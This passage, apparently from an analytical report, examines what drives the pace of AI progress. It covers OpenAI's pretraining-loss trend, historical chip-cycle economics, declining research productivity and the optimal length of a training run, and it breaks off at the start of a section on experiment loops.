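The finding also implies that the next big improvement will be harder to recognise, because a method that helps only in large runs will look mediocre in the small ones that researchers can afford to repeat. Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem with an older method. They could not train an LSTM at the size of a frontier model, so their total relies on extrapolating from smaller ones.

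### What has lasted since 2017

The transformer is nearly ten years old, and almost every leading language model still uses some form of it, though researchers have replaced most of its parts.

| Part | Around 2017 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, which relates tokens to one another | full multi-head attention | grouped-query (2023), latent (2024), Kimi Delta Attention (2025) |
| Position, which records the order of tokens | fixed wave patterns | rotary embeddings (2021), extended by YaRN (2023) |
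| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | Adam (2014) | AdamW (2017), Muon (2024) |
| Post-training, which follows the main run | little or none | human feedback (2022), direct preference training (2023), reinforcement learning on checkable answers (2024) |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, combine several of these techniques. A transformer's attention heads search earlier text for relevant tokens, and in an ordinary transformer each head stores its own record of that text. Each gpt-oss layer has 64 heads but only 8 sets of records, so eight heads share each set and the records take up an eighth of the memory. The models use rotary embeddings to track the order of tokens, and YaRN to extend those embeddings to texts of about 131,000 tokens.

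Newer designs such as Kimi Delta Attention go further. It compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so the computing resources it needs grow much more slowly with the length of the text. Tunguz (2026) gives it as an example of continuing innovation by developers of open models. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, and within a year the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

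Replacing one part of a model is much easier than replacing its whole design. A laboratory can swap one attention method for another and keep its data, most of its software and much of its knowledge of how models behave at large scale. A successor to the transformer would have to compete without any of that, on chips and libraries that companies have spent years fitting to transformers. Its advantages might also appear only in very large training runs.

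Post-training has changed fastest, partly because a lab can apply a new method to a model it already has without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. This helps explain how companies can release a new version every month or so.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually direct view of pretraining, the main training stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct token. The average loss over a text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

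*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. Pachocki proposed that laboratories use this measure to agree on common limits.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 models against release date and fitted two connected straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

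Based on the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, more than in the previous three to four years. This is surprising because loss usually falls more slowly over time, even when training computation grows by the same factor every year. A steeper fall requires a much larger increase in computation, better methods or both.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break. Only a few models came after February 2026, so each has a large effect on the second slope. The first slope is also close to zero, so small changes to it change the ratio a lot. If loss had been falling by 0.03 a year before then, the ratio would be about five.

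OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o, which is one reason to doubt the first slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this change. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model predicts the text just as well. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress made in 2024, but it would not explain a drop in 2026.

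OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service less than five months later. According to Mowshowitz, its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months after it. OpenAI had therefore already trained a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5, but at a size it chose not to keep offering. If we counted only record-setting models, the data would show an early drop in loss, a long plateau and then the 2026 drop.

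This fits an explanation by the LessWrong user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in early 2026 it applied two years of accumulated research at once. It then used computing power it already had for larger runs. If loss had fallen steadily by about 0.05 a year from the start, it would have reached roughly the same level by November 2026. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, so its next few models will be a fair test of the explanation.

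Another weakness is that the sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and contains only code. A model trained on more or better code would score well on it without improving as much at medicine or law. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the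 frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and made the same objection to using loss alone as a limit. He still considers loss an excellent way to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Trends in loss and in the capability indices can change at different times. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in early December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, while a capability benchmark may let the model reason for thousands of tokens before it answers. From 2024 to 2025, reasoning raised benchmark scores while loss hardly moved. If more of the gains now come from pretraining and fewer from longer reasoning, loss can fall much faster while the indices keep rising at their old rate.

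## Did earlier, shorter technology cycles speed up progress?

AI's speed-up is too recent for anyone to be sure of its cause, but economists have had 25 years to study an earlier one. In the mid-1990s, chip makers began introducing new manufacturing processes about every two years instead of every three. Around the same time, the prices of chips and computers started to fall much faster, and US economic growth picked up.

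In an address to the American Economic Association, *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson (2001) argued that tougher competition had shortened the chip cycle and that the shorter cycle had made chips cheaper more quickly. Businesses then invested far more in computers because they were cheaper. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, a shorter account of the same work in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computer prices, adjusted for performance, fell 16% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 32% a year from 1995 to 1999. Economic growth rose from 2.4% to 4.1% a year between those periods, and the production of information technology contributed 0.6 of the extra 1.7 percentage points.

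Jorgenson warned that the faster growth might not last, because it depended on the two-year cycle continuing. He also pointed out that no existing model of the chip market explained why the cycle had shortened.

### What a shorter cycle should do to prices

Suppose each new process fits four times as many devices into the same area of silicon, and processing that area always costs the same. If a new process arrives every T years, the cost of a device is multiplied each year by

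4^(−1/T)

At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Microprocessors and Computers* (2002), Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, presented a calculation that the cost falls 37% a year with a three-year cycle and 50% a year with a two-year cycle. He doubted it even then, saying the change was hard to detect in the prices of memory chips, which also rise and fall with shortages and gluts.

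The calculation also overstates the savings. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, redid it using the fact that a new process typically made the smallest features 30% narrower, which halved the area of a device (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). A chip with four times as many devices then needed twice as much silicon, so each device cost half as much, not a quarter. Memory designers did somewhat better, partly by building memory cells in three dimensions, and their chips grew only about 1.4-fold per generation.

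| Growth in chip area when devices quadruple | Yearly fall in cost per device, three-year cycle | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (finer features alone) | 21% | 29% |
| 1.4× (memory chips, historically) | 30% | 41% |
| None | 37% | 50% |

In the late 1990s, the quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year, much faster than any entry in the table. Flamm concluded that much of the fall must have come from temporary causes, such as tougher competition and swings in demand. He expected prices to fall by a little over 40% a year in the long run.

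### Costs, margins and better designs

A price can fall because a chip costs less to make or because its maker accepts a smaller profit. The economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel separated these causes in 2006, using the accounts of Intel, the largest maker of microprocessors, and Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips. They started from an identity:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

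The researchers attributed any remaining fall in the quality-adjusted price mainly to design improvements that transistor counts miss. The table shows how much each part contributed to the faster fall in prices.

| | Memory chips | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1990–95 and 1995–2001 | 1988–94 and 1994–2001 |
| Yearly price fall | 15%, then 54% | 30%, then 63% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 39 | 33 |
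| From shrinking margins | 29 | 8 |
| From cheaper transistors | 21 | 3 |
| From the residual | −1 | 25 |
| Overlap between margins and costs | −10 | −3 |

Micron's costs are the best direct evidence for Jorgenson's argument. Its cost per transistor fell 25% a year before 1995 and 45% a year afterwards, close to Flamm's figures of 30% and 41% for memory chips. But changes in margins explain even more of the faster fall in memory prices than costs do, because margins grew before 1995 and shrank afterwards. Manufacturers had added a great deal of capacity by late 1995, and prices dropped steeply for the next two and a half years.

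Intel's cost per transistor fell at almost the same rate before and after the cycle changed. Microprocessor prices began to fall faster, and the other figures leave three-quarters of that acceleration unexplained. Designers had added cache, a small, fast memory on or near the processor, and faster connections to the rest of the computer. The spread of the internet had probably also made buyers willing to pay more for speed. The unexplained share also includes any errors in the other figures.

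In *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2005) examined Intel's prices chip by chip. Between 1993 and 1999, the quality-adjusted index fell by an average of 24% per quarter, but the average price of a chip fell by only 2%. Buyers kept paying about the same per chip but got much better chips. Intel's manufacturing margin shrank from 88% of microprocessor revenue to 73%, which explains about 6 of the 24 percentage points. Margins shrank equally fast before and after 1995, so they don't explain why the index fell faster after that year.

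The 2006 analysis gave margins a larger role partly because its comparison began in 1988, when Intel's margins were still growing. The results of both methods also depend on the definition of quality. Aizcorbe inferred a new chip's quality from how much more buyers paid for it, so a change in buyers' tastes counts as a change in the chip's quality.

A shorter cycle could also be a result of faster progress or stronger competition. *Moore's Law, Competition and Intel's Productivity in the Mid-1990s* (Aizcorbe, 2005) models a monopolist that pays a fixed cost for each launch and decides how many chips to launch over a period. The better the next chip will be, the faster the current one loses value. The company then gives up less revenue by withdrawing the current chip early, so it launches more often. A better chip from a rival has the same effect, and AMD was becoming more competitive with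 Intel in those years. More frequent launches and steeper price falls could therefore have appeared together without either causing the other.

### Measuring speed instead of price

Studying performance avoids the problem of margins. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, used benchmark results for 453 Intel processors released between 1971 and 2008. In the model, performance depends on the length of a transistor, ℓ:

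performance ∝ (1/ℓ)^(1 + 2α)

The 1 accounts for smaller transistors switching faster. The 2α accounts for the number of transistors growing with 1/ℓ², where α measures how well a design turns extra transistors into speed. Pillai estimated α separately for three periods. Combining each estimate with the average shrink in that period gives the gain per generation, and dividing that gain by the interval between generations gives the pace of progress.

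| Period | Years between processes | Performance gain per generation | Implied growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 4.35 | 2.9× | 27% | 28% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.03 | 2.5× | 57% | 50% |
| 2001–2008 | 2.10 | 1.6× | 24% | 23% |

The fairly close match between the last two columns is weak evidence for the model, because Pillai estimated α from the same performance data. The table still helps separate the effect of the interval from that of the gain per generation. In the 1990s the interval halved while the gain shrank only slightly, so performance grew almost twice as fast. If the performance of Intel's chips had risen 2.5-fold every 4.35 years, it would have grown by only 23% a year.

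After 2000, the interval between generations stayed at about two years, but each generation brought a smaller gain, and the pace of improvement fell by more than half. The Pentium 4 ran too hot to be made any faster, so Intel changed to processors with several cores, each able to run its own instructions. Many programs could not divide their work among cores, so the extra transistors added less speed.

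(The interval of 4.35 years is longer than the three years in Jorgenson's account because Intel took larger steps before 1990, with an average shrink of about 40%. At that rate, a standard 30% shrink took three years.)

Pillai's model also explains how generations could get shorter without each one bringing a smaller gain. Changing to a new process is expensive (Intel put the cost of one at $7 billion), so the best policy is to wait until the available equipment is far enough ahead of the equipment in use. Pillai estimates that Intel adopted about every fourth improvement in equipment, both before and after its cycle shortened. The cycle shortened because equipment makers had started producing improvements twice as fast. If Intel had instead divided the same progress into smaller steps, it would have launched new processes more often without improving its chips any faster.

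### Why equipment improved faster

Flamm describes an effort to shorten the cycle. In the 1980s, US chip makers had fallen behind Japanese ones in manufacturing. The US companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new plan to shorten the time between technologies.

The US industry also began publishing a roadmap of what each future process would require and when. A new process needs lithography machines, materials and many other tools at the same time, so one late supplier can delay everyone. The 1994 edition was still based on three-year intervals, but the next process, at 250 nanometres, arrived a year early. The 1997 edition switched to two-year intervals. The 1999 edition forecast a return to three years, but chip makers ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre process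 in 2001, after another two-year interval.

Flamm gives the roadmap only part of the credit. Pressure from Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers would have given US companies reason to hurry anyway. The roadmap may also have worked partly by persuading suppliers that everyone else was about to speed up, which made it risky to plan for a new process in three years when rivals might have one in two.

### The missing price falls

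*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimates that microprocessor prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. The official US producer price index showed them falling only 6% a year, which made progress in microprocessors seem to have almost stopped.

The official method tracked each chip's price over time, which had worked well when Intel cut the prices of old chips as new ones arrived. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about a fifth of those launched after 2009.

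Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, and a year later launches one twice as fast at the same price, without changing the old chip's price. An index that compares each chip only with itself shows no change, although the price of a given amount of speed has halved. Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price depended on measured performance among recently launched chips, and tracked how that relationship changed. The list prices are an imperfect guide because nobody outside Intel knows what large customers paid. But even without adjusting for quality, the average list price of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013.

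The same problem now affects AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of using a model of given capability falls about 70% a year. An index that follows each model version separately falls only 14% a year. When weighted by usage, that index rises 11% a year, because two popular models became more expensive after their introductory offers ended. Almost all the improvement comes from new models, and the old ones lose customers instead of becoming cheaper.

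### What survives of Jorgenson's claim

Byrne and colleagues find that Intel took an average of 2.9 years to shrink its chip features by 30% up to 1994, and 1.9 years from then until 2014. The date when the cycle shortened is less certain. Microprocessor prices began falling faster in 1994, and the history of lithography also suggests 1993 or 1994, but the industry's 2005 roadmap moved the start of the two-year cycle to 1998. If that later date is right, the shorter cycle came too late to have caused the faster fall in prices.

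Pillai's results support the central claim that shorter cycles made processors improve faster. The collapse in prices overstated the speedup because it also reflected shrinking margins on memory chips and better microprocessor designs. Jorgenson was right that the extreme price falls might be temporary, but they ended even though the two-year cycle continued. Microprocessor prices fell about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004, close to Flamm's forecast.

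The direct effect on the whole economy is smaller than the price figures might suggest. Pillai estimates that making better microprocessors added 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth in the 1990s, compared with 0.02 before and 0.03 afterwards. The estimate excludes the gains from using the faster computers, which should be most of the benefit.

### Do generations get shorter in general?

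The chip industry might be unusual, so it helps to look at other products. *Industry Clockspeed*, a 1999 study by Haim Mendelson and Ravindran Pillai (not the Pillai of the processor model), used survey data from electronics businesses to measure how fast different parts of the industry change. It combined the share of revenue from new products, the length of product life cycles, and how fast the prices of parts and materials fall. Businesses in the faster-changing parts of the industry also developed products faster and redesigned them more often.

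This shows that companies match their pace to their market's, but not that either pace produces more progress. A company can raise its share of revenue from new products by selling minor revisions under new names. Because chips were among the main parts in electronics, a computer maker's clockspeed in the 1990s also partly measured the fall in chip prices.

In *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry* (1998), Barry Bayus tested the popular belief that product lives were shrinking. He used data on desktop personal computers sold between 1974 and 1992, and distinguished the life of an underlying technology, such as a type of processor, from the life of a single model. He found little evidence that manufacturers were systematically replacing their products sooner.

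The belief could still arise because new products appear more often when more companies make them, even if each product lasts as long as before. The same is true of counts of AI models from many laboratories. However, Bayus's data end just before the chip cycle changed, so they can't show whether computer makers then followed it. Aizcorbe's data show that Intel's desktop processors spent less time on the market from about 1995.

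Customers might also adopt each generation faster than the last. In their 2010 paper *Does New Product Growth Accelerate Across Technology Generations?*, Stefan Stremersch, Eitan Muller and Renana Peres studied 39 generations of technology in 12 product markets. Later generations reached takeoff, the point where slow early sales turn into rapid growth, sooner after launch. After takeoff, their sales grew no faster than those of earlier generations.

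The study attributes the earlier takeoff to the passage of time, not to the change of generation. If so, the fourth generation of one product should take off about as fast as the first generation of another introduced in the same year. Richer customers, better communications and wider distribution could all help new products of every kind, though the study can't determine how much each contributed.

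These three studies are about products and sales. An industry could replace its products at a steady rate while the research behind each replacement became much more expensive, and there is good evidence that this happened with chips.

### More researchers for the same pace

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the cost of sustaining Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020. They divided the research spending of chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an approximate number of researchers. They then used a simple relationship:

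growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at about 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of almost 7% a year. Taken literally, this implies that if the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, transistor counts would have been growing by only about 2% a year by 2014.

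The steady pace of new chips therefore hid rapid growth in research effort. This also changes what we should conclude from the 1990s, because while SEMATECH and the roadmap may have helped companies use their researchers better, companies were also hiring many more of them. If this relationship holds, an industry that wants to halve its cycle by adding researchers would need twice as many at first, and still more each year to maintain the new pace.

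Critics object to using a constant growth rate as the standard. Jorgenson notes that Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and that the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling the first number adds 2,300 transistors, and doubling the second adds 42 million. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and his colleagues use percentages because they are testing the assumption in standard theories of economic growth that a fixed number of researchers can produce a constant percentage improvement.

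Their figure for researchers may also be too high, because chip companies spend research money on reducing power use and designing new products as well as on fitting in more transistors. Rival companies often solve the same problem separately, so some of the fall in productivity may come from duplicated work rather than harder problems. These objections could reduce the factor of 18 considerably, but they are less likely to eliminate the decline, since the industry's research effort grew so much while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same.

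The finding comes from a period when nearly all researchers were people, whose number can't double every few months, so it is not a permanent limit on the pace of progress. If AI systems can do a large part of the work, research effort could grow much faster than it did in the chip industry.

### More papers, slower turnover

Fields that produce more research may replace old ideas more slowly. For their 2021 paper *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already famous, and its list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year.

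In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to ever join the most-cited group.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones. A busy reviewer can quickly understand a new idea that relates to a famous paper, but may not make the effort to understand one that fits nothing familiar. A good idea also needs time to gain attention before more papers arrive. If Chu and Evans are right, producing papers faster could make it harder for new ideas to displace old ones.

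AI research fits this pattern only partly. The transformer has been the dominant design for almost ten years, while the number of papers has grown sharply. But researchers have replaced most of its parts in that time. A list of leading papers would show the lasting design more clearly than these internal changes.

The main weakness of this evidence is that citations measure attention rather than progress. Many of the most-cited papers describe a method or software, and a field can advance quickly while everyone keeps using the same tool. The study is also observational. Fields grew during the same decades in which online search and pressure to publish changed how people cite, so the effects of those changes are hard to separate from the effect of field size.

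Chu and Evans also used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that missing reference lists in citation databases can produce false trends in such scores, because a paper with no recorded sources looks highly disruptive. The finding that large fields concentrate their citations on a stable group of papers doesn't depend on the score, so this criticism doesn't affect it.

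## When does it pay to wait for the next generation?

Anyone with a very long computation to run can start it now, or wait and buy a faster machine for the same money. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-joking paper, works out which choice finishes first.

### The waiting calculation

Let N be the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today, and suppose that speed per dollar doubles every 18 months. A machine bought after a wait of s months is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so it does the job in N · 2^(−s/18) months. Counting the wait, the job finishes after

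s + N · 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. At the start, a month of waiting shortens the second term by about N · (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting therefore helps only if that is more than one month, which means

N > 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months

If a job would take more than 26 months on today's machine, it finishes soonest if it starts when a new machine could do the work in 26 months. After that, another month of waiting saves less than a month of computing. For a job that would take N months today, the best wait is 26 · ln(N/26) months.

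Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine. A year later, a new machine is 1.59 times as fast and does the job in 26 months. The total is 38 months including the wait, so waiting a year brings the result forward by 3.25 months. Waiting too long cancels this gain. A 40-month job delayed by 25 months finishes at about the same time as if it had started at once.

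The savings are much larger for very long jobs:

| Time on today's machine | Best wait | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months | none | 26 months | none |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 5 years | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |

In *Simulations*, the chemist Daan Frenkel (2012) reaches the same threshold for molecular simulations. He imagines a race between a group that starts at once and a rival that waits for a faster computer. He stresses that the calculation uses elapsed time, not processor time. A job that needs ten processor-years takes only about five weeks on 100 processors, so its owner should start immediately. He also admits that it is somewhat unrealistic to assume nobody upgrades the computer during the job.

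Hardware now improves more slowly than the calculation assumes. The threshold is 40 months if price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year, and 30 months if it grows 1.49-fold, as Epoch AI now estimates. No known AI training run lasts anywhere near 30 months.

Real chips also arrive in steps. If a chip that is g times as fast for the same money goes on sale in w months, waiting for it helps when

N > w · g/(g − 1)

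Suppose the next chip costs the same as the current one and is 1.6 times as fast, as Rubin is compared with Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic. If the new chip is a year away, a job will finish sooner by waiting for it only if the job would take more than 32 months on the current chip. If the new chip is three months away, the threshold drops to eight months.

### The longest sensible training run

An AI laboratory aims to have the best model it can by a certain date, rather than to finish a fixed amount of computing, and it benefits from better training methods as well as better chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the calculation to this case.

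Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r. A run of length L has to start L before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that time. The effective computation it delivers, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, is proportional to

L · e^(−rL)

Starting an L-day run one day earlier adds a fraction 1/L to the computing time but lowers efficiency by a fraction r, the daily rate of improvement. The two effects balance when L = 1/r. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, r is ln 2 per 18 months, which again gives a threshold of 26 months.

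In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 14 to 15 months. A developer who trained for longer would be beaten by one who started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI updated the figure in 2025, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold:

r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

The best length is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of r comes from algorithms, so faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length a lot, while the newer hardware estimate hardly changes it.

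| Yearly algorithmic progress | Limit if hardware improves 1.35-fold | Limit if hardware improves 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 30-fold | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |

Two recent results give reason to take the lower rows seriously. Faster algorithmic progress may partly explain the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured in 2026. Magic reports that its training became 505 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, or about 30-fold a year, though some of this gain came from catching up, because the company had started well behind the best open models.

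Magic's last improvement was a factor of 24 between July and September. By the step formula, any run started in July that would take more than about two months could have finished sooner if it had waited for the September methods. But nobody could have known that in July, and a laboratory that put off every run until the next breakthrough would never train anything.

A run can be much shorter or longer than the best length and still deliver most of the maximum effective computation. If the best length is 8.6 months, a run half that long delivers 82% of the maximum, a run twice as long delivers 74%, and a three-month run delivers 67%. A laboratory with another reason to finish early therefore loses relatively little computation by doing so.

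### How long runs actually take

Epoch AI collected training times for 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when published. Typical training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

The largest runs don't show this growth after 2023. A separate Epoch AI table of training times, which ends in July 2025, has six models that used more than 10^25 operations:

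| Model | Published | Operations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

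Training runs became much longer after GPT-3, which took only 15 days in 2020, but most of the increase came before GPT-4. Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in about the same time. Some of these durations are outside estimates, and there are only six models, but the durations don't show a steady increase towards nine months. The longest runs in the table were smaller ones, such as Falcon-180B at 180 days and OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, at 296 days.

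Developers have published little about their runs in 2026. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models and groups of models, and only two met their standard for disclosing how long development took. Some smaller developers do give figures. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 A100s. For the largest runs, gw cites outside estimates of three to four months, but Epoch's trend would now put them at over seven months.

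If gw's figure is right, the largest runs are about as long as they were in 2023. But the limit may have come down, which would put them closer to it. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a three-month run would deliver 92% of the maximum.

### Do laboratories choose run lengths this way?

Critics tested the model in 2023 on 95 training runs, mostly from Epoch's own data, and found little sign that developers make the trade-off it describes. The average run used a GPU design that was two and a half years old and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. If developers had delayed runs to get better chips, they should have been using newer designs. The larger runs used equally old designs, and in nearly every year, shorter runs used no better chips than longer ones.

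Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they didn't plan around future hardware because it was too hard to predict. Most runs also finish before a new chip arrives, so starting a little later would usually have meant using the same chip.

But the test ruled out only the strictest version of the model, which set a limit of 5.4 months, because the longest run in the data took six months. The critics thought the other limits plausible. Epoch replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. It still expects a limit of around a year to hold, because a developer who trains for longer can be overtaken whether or not anyone does the calculation.

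More fundamentally, the model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of the run, although the owner still has them afterwards. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead counts only the value the chips lose during the run. It assumes they keep about 72% of their value after a year, so a three-month run uses up around 8%. Laboratories also buy chips for many purposes. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released.

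If a laboratory can rent chips or borrow them from other work, 30,000 chips for one month cost about as much as 10,000 for three. It should then start as late as possible, with the newest methods and as many chips as it can get. This objection is therefore a reason for shorter runs, not longer ones. The limited number of chips available and the difficulty of splitting one run among more of them keep runs from shrinking to a week.

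Growing budgets could also lower the limit. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, so a laboratory that waits can expect more money as well as better chips and methods. If it had to buy everything at the start, the limit would drop from 8.6 months to 4.5. Epoch AI leaves this effect out because engineers can now add new chips during a run, so a laboratory can start early and spend later funds on the same model instead of waiting for them.

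*SHARE* (2026) describes a small example of changing hardware partway through training. Its developers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on eight A100s for 167 hours, then moved it to 20 H100s on a Dutch supercomputer for about 225 more. But new chips can take a lot of work to adopt, and a few weeks of trouble can cancel their advantage in a three-month run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists the problems that the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, had when training it on Nvidia's B200s. Some of the necessary software didn't yet support the chips properly. The developers also lost 22% of their throughput when they went from 16 machines to 60, and had to retune the system to recover it.

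Competition also favours shorter runs. Suppose a laboratory owns its chips and can choose between one eight-month run and two four-month runs, each from scratch. If methods improve threefold a year, the second short run is 1.44 times as efficient as the long one. It takes half as long, so it ends up with 72% as much effective computation, and it finishes at the same time as the long run. But with two short runs, the laboratory has a model to sell after four months and a chance to correct its mistakes. Epoch AI thinks that similar market pressure led OpenAI not to spend longer training GPT-5.

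A flaw in the method may spoil months of work in a long training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that laboratories need experiments to make sure the algorithm is right before they commit to a large run. Magic, for example, tests each change on three small models, trains at a tenth of full size every few weeks, and does a full-scale run only every few months.

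### Continuing an old model

A developer can often adopt better methods by continuing to train a model it already has, whereas all these calculations assume that it has to start again. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six models this way, starting each stage from the parameters that the previous one had produced. The team changed the mix of training data partway through the largest model's pretraining, and later taught that model to handle longer texts. Post-training took another 13.3 days.

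The team also made it easier to decide later how long to train. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which requires planning the run's length in advance, and a model trained at a very low rate is harder to improve afterwards. For all but the smallest model, the team kept the rate constant throughout pretraining and averaged the last few saved versions instead, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate.

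If an improvement works on an existing model, there is no reason to delay the run for it. New data and post-training methods are usually of this kind. A new architecture often isn't, because the old parameters don't fit it. Suppose such an improvement makes training m times as efficient when a run has completed a fraction f of its work. Starting again finishes sooner than carrying on only if

m > 1/(1 − f)

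Restarting a run with a new method halfway through is worthwhile only if the method is more than twice as efficient. When the run is 90% complete, the method must be more than ten times as efficient. At threefold progress a year, methods improve only about 1.15-fold in the first half of a three-month run, so the laboratory should normally finish the run and use the new architecture in the next one.

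Continuing a long training run can take more computation than starting over with a better design. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five for about ten months, repeatedly changing its design and transferring the old parameters each time. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed about a fifth of the computation and became the stronger player. But OpenAI had found that design by working on the first run, so it could not have waited ten months and started with it.

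## How much does a faster experiment loop speed up research?

OpenAI reached the final design of OpenAI Five by repeating an experiment loop of idea, implementation, run, analysis and decision. A laboratory can learn more in a year by going through the loop faster or by running more experiments at once. A faster loop usually helps more, because each round can build on the results of the last.

### Rounds and trials

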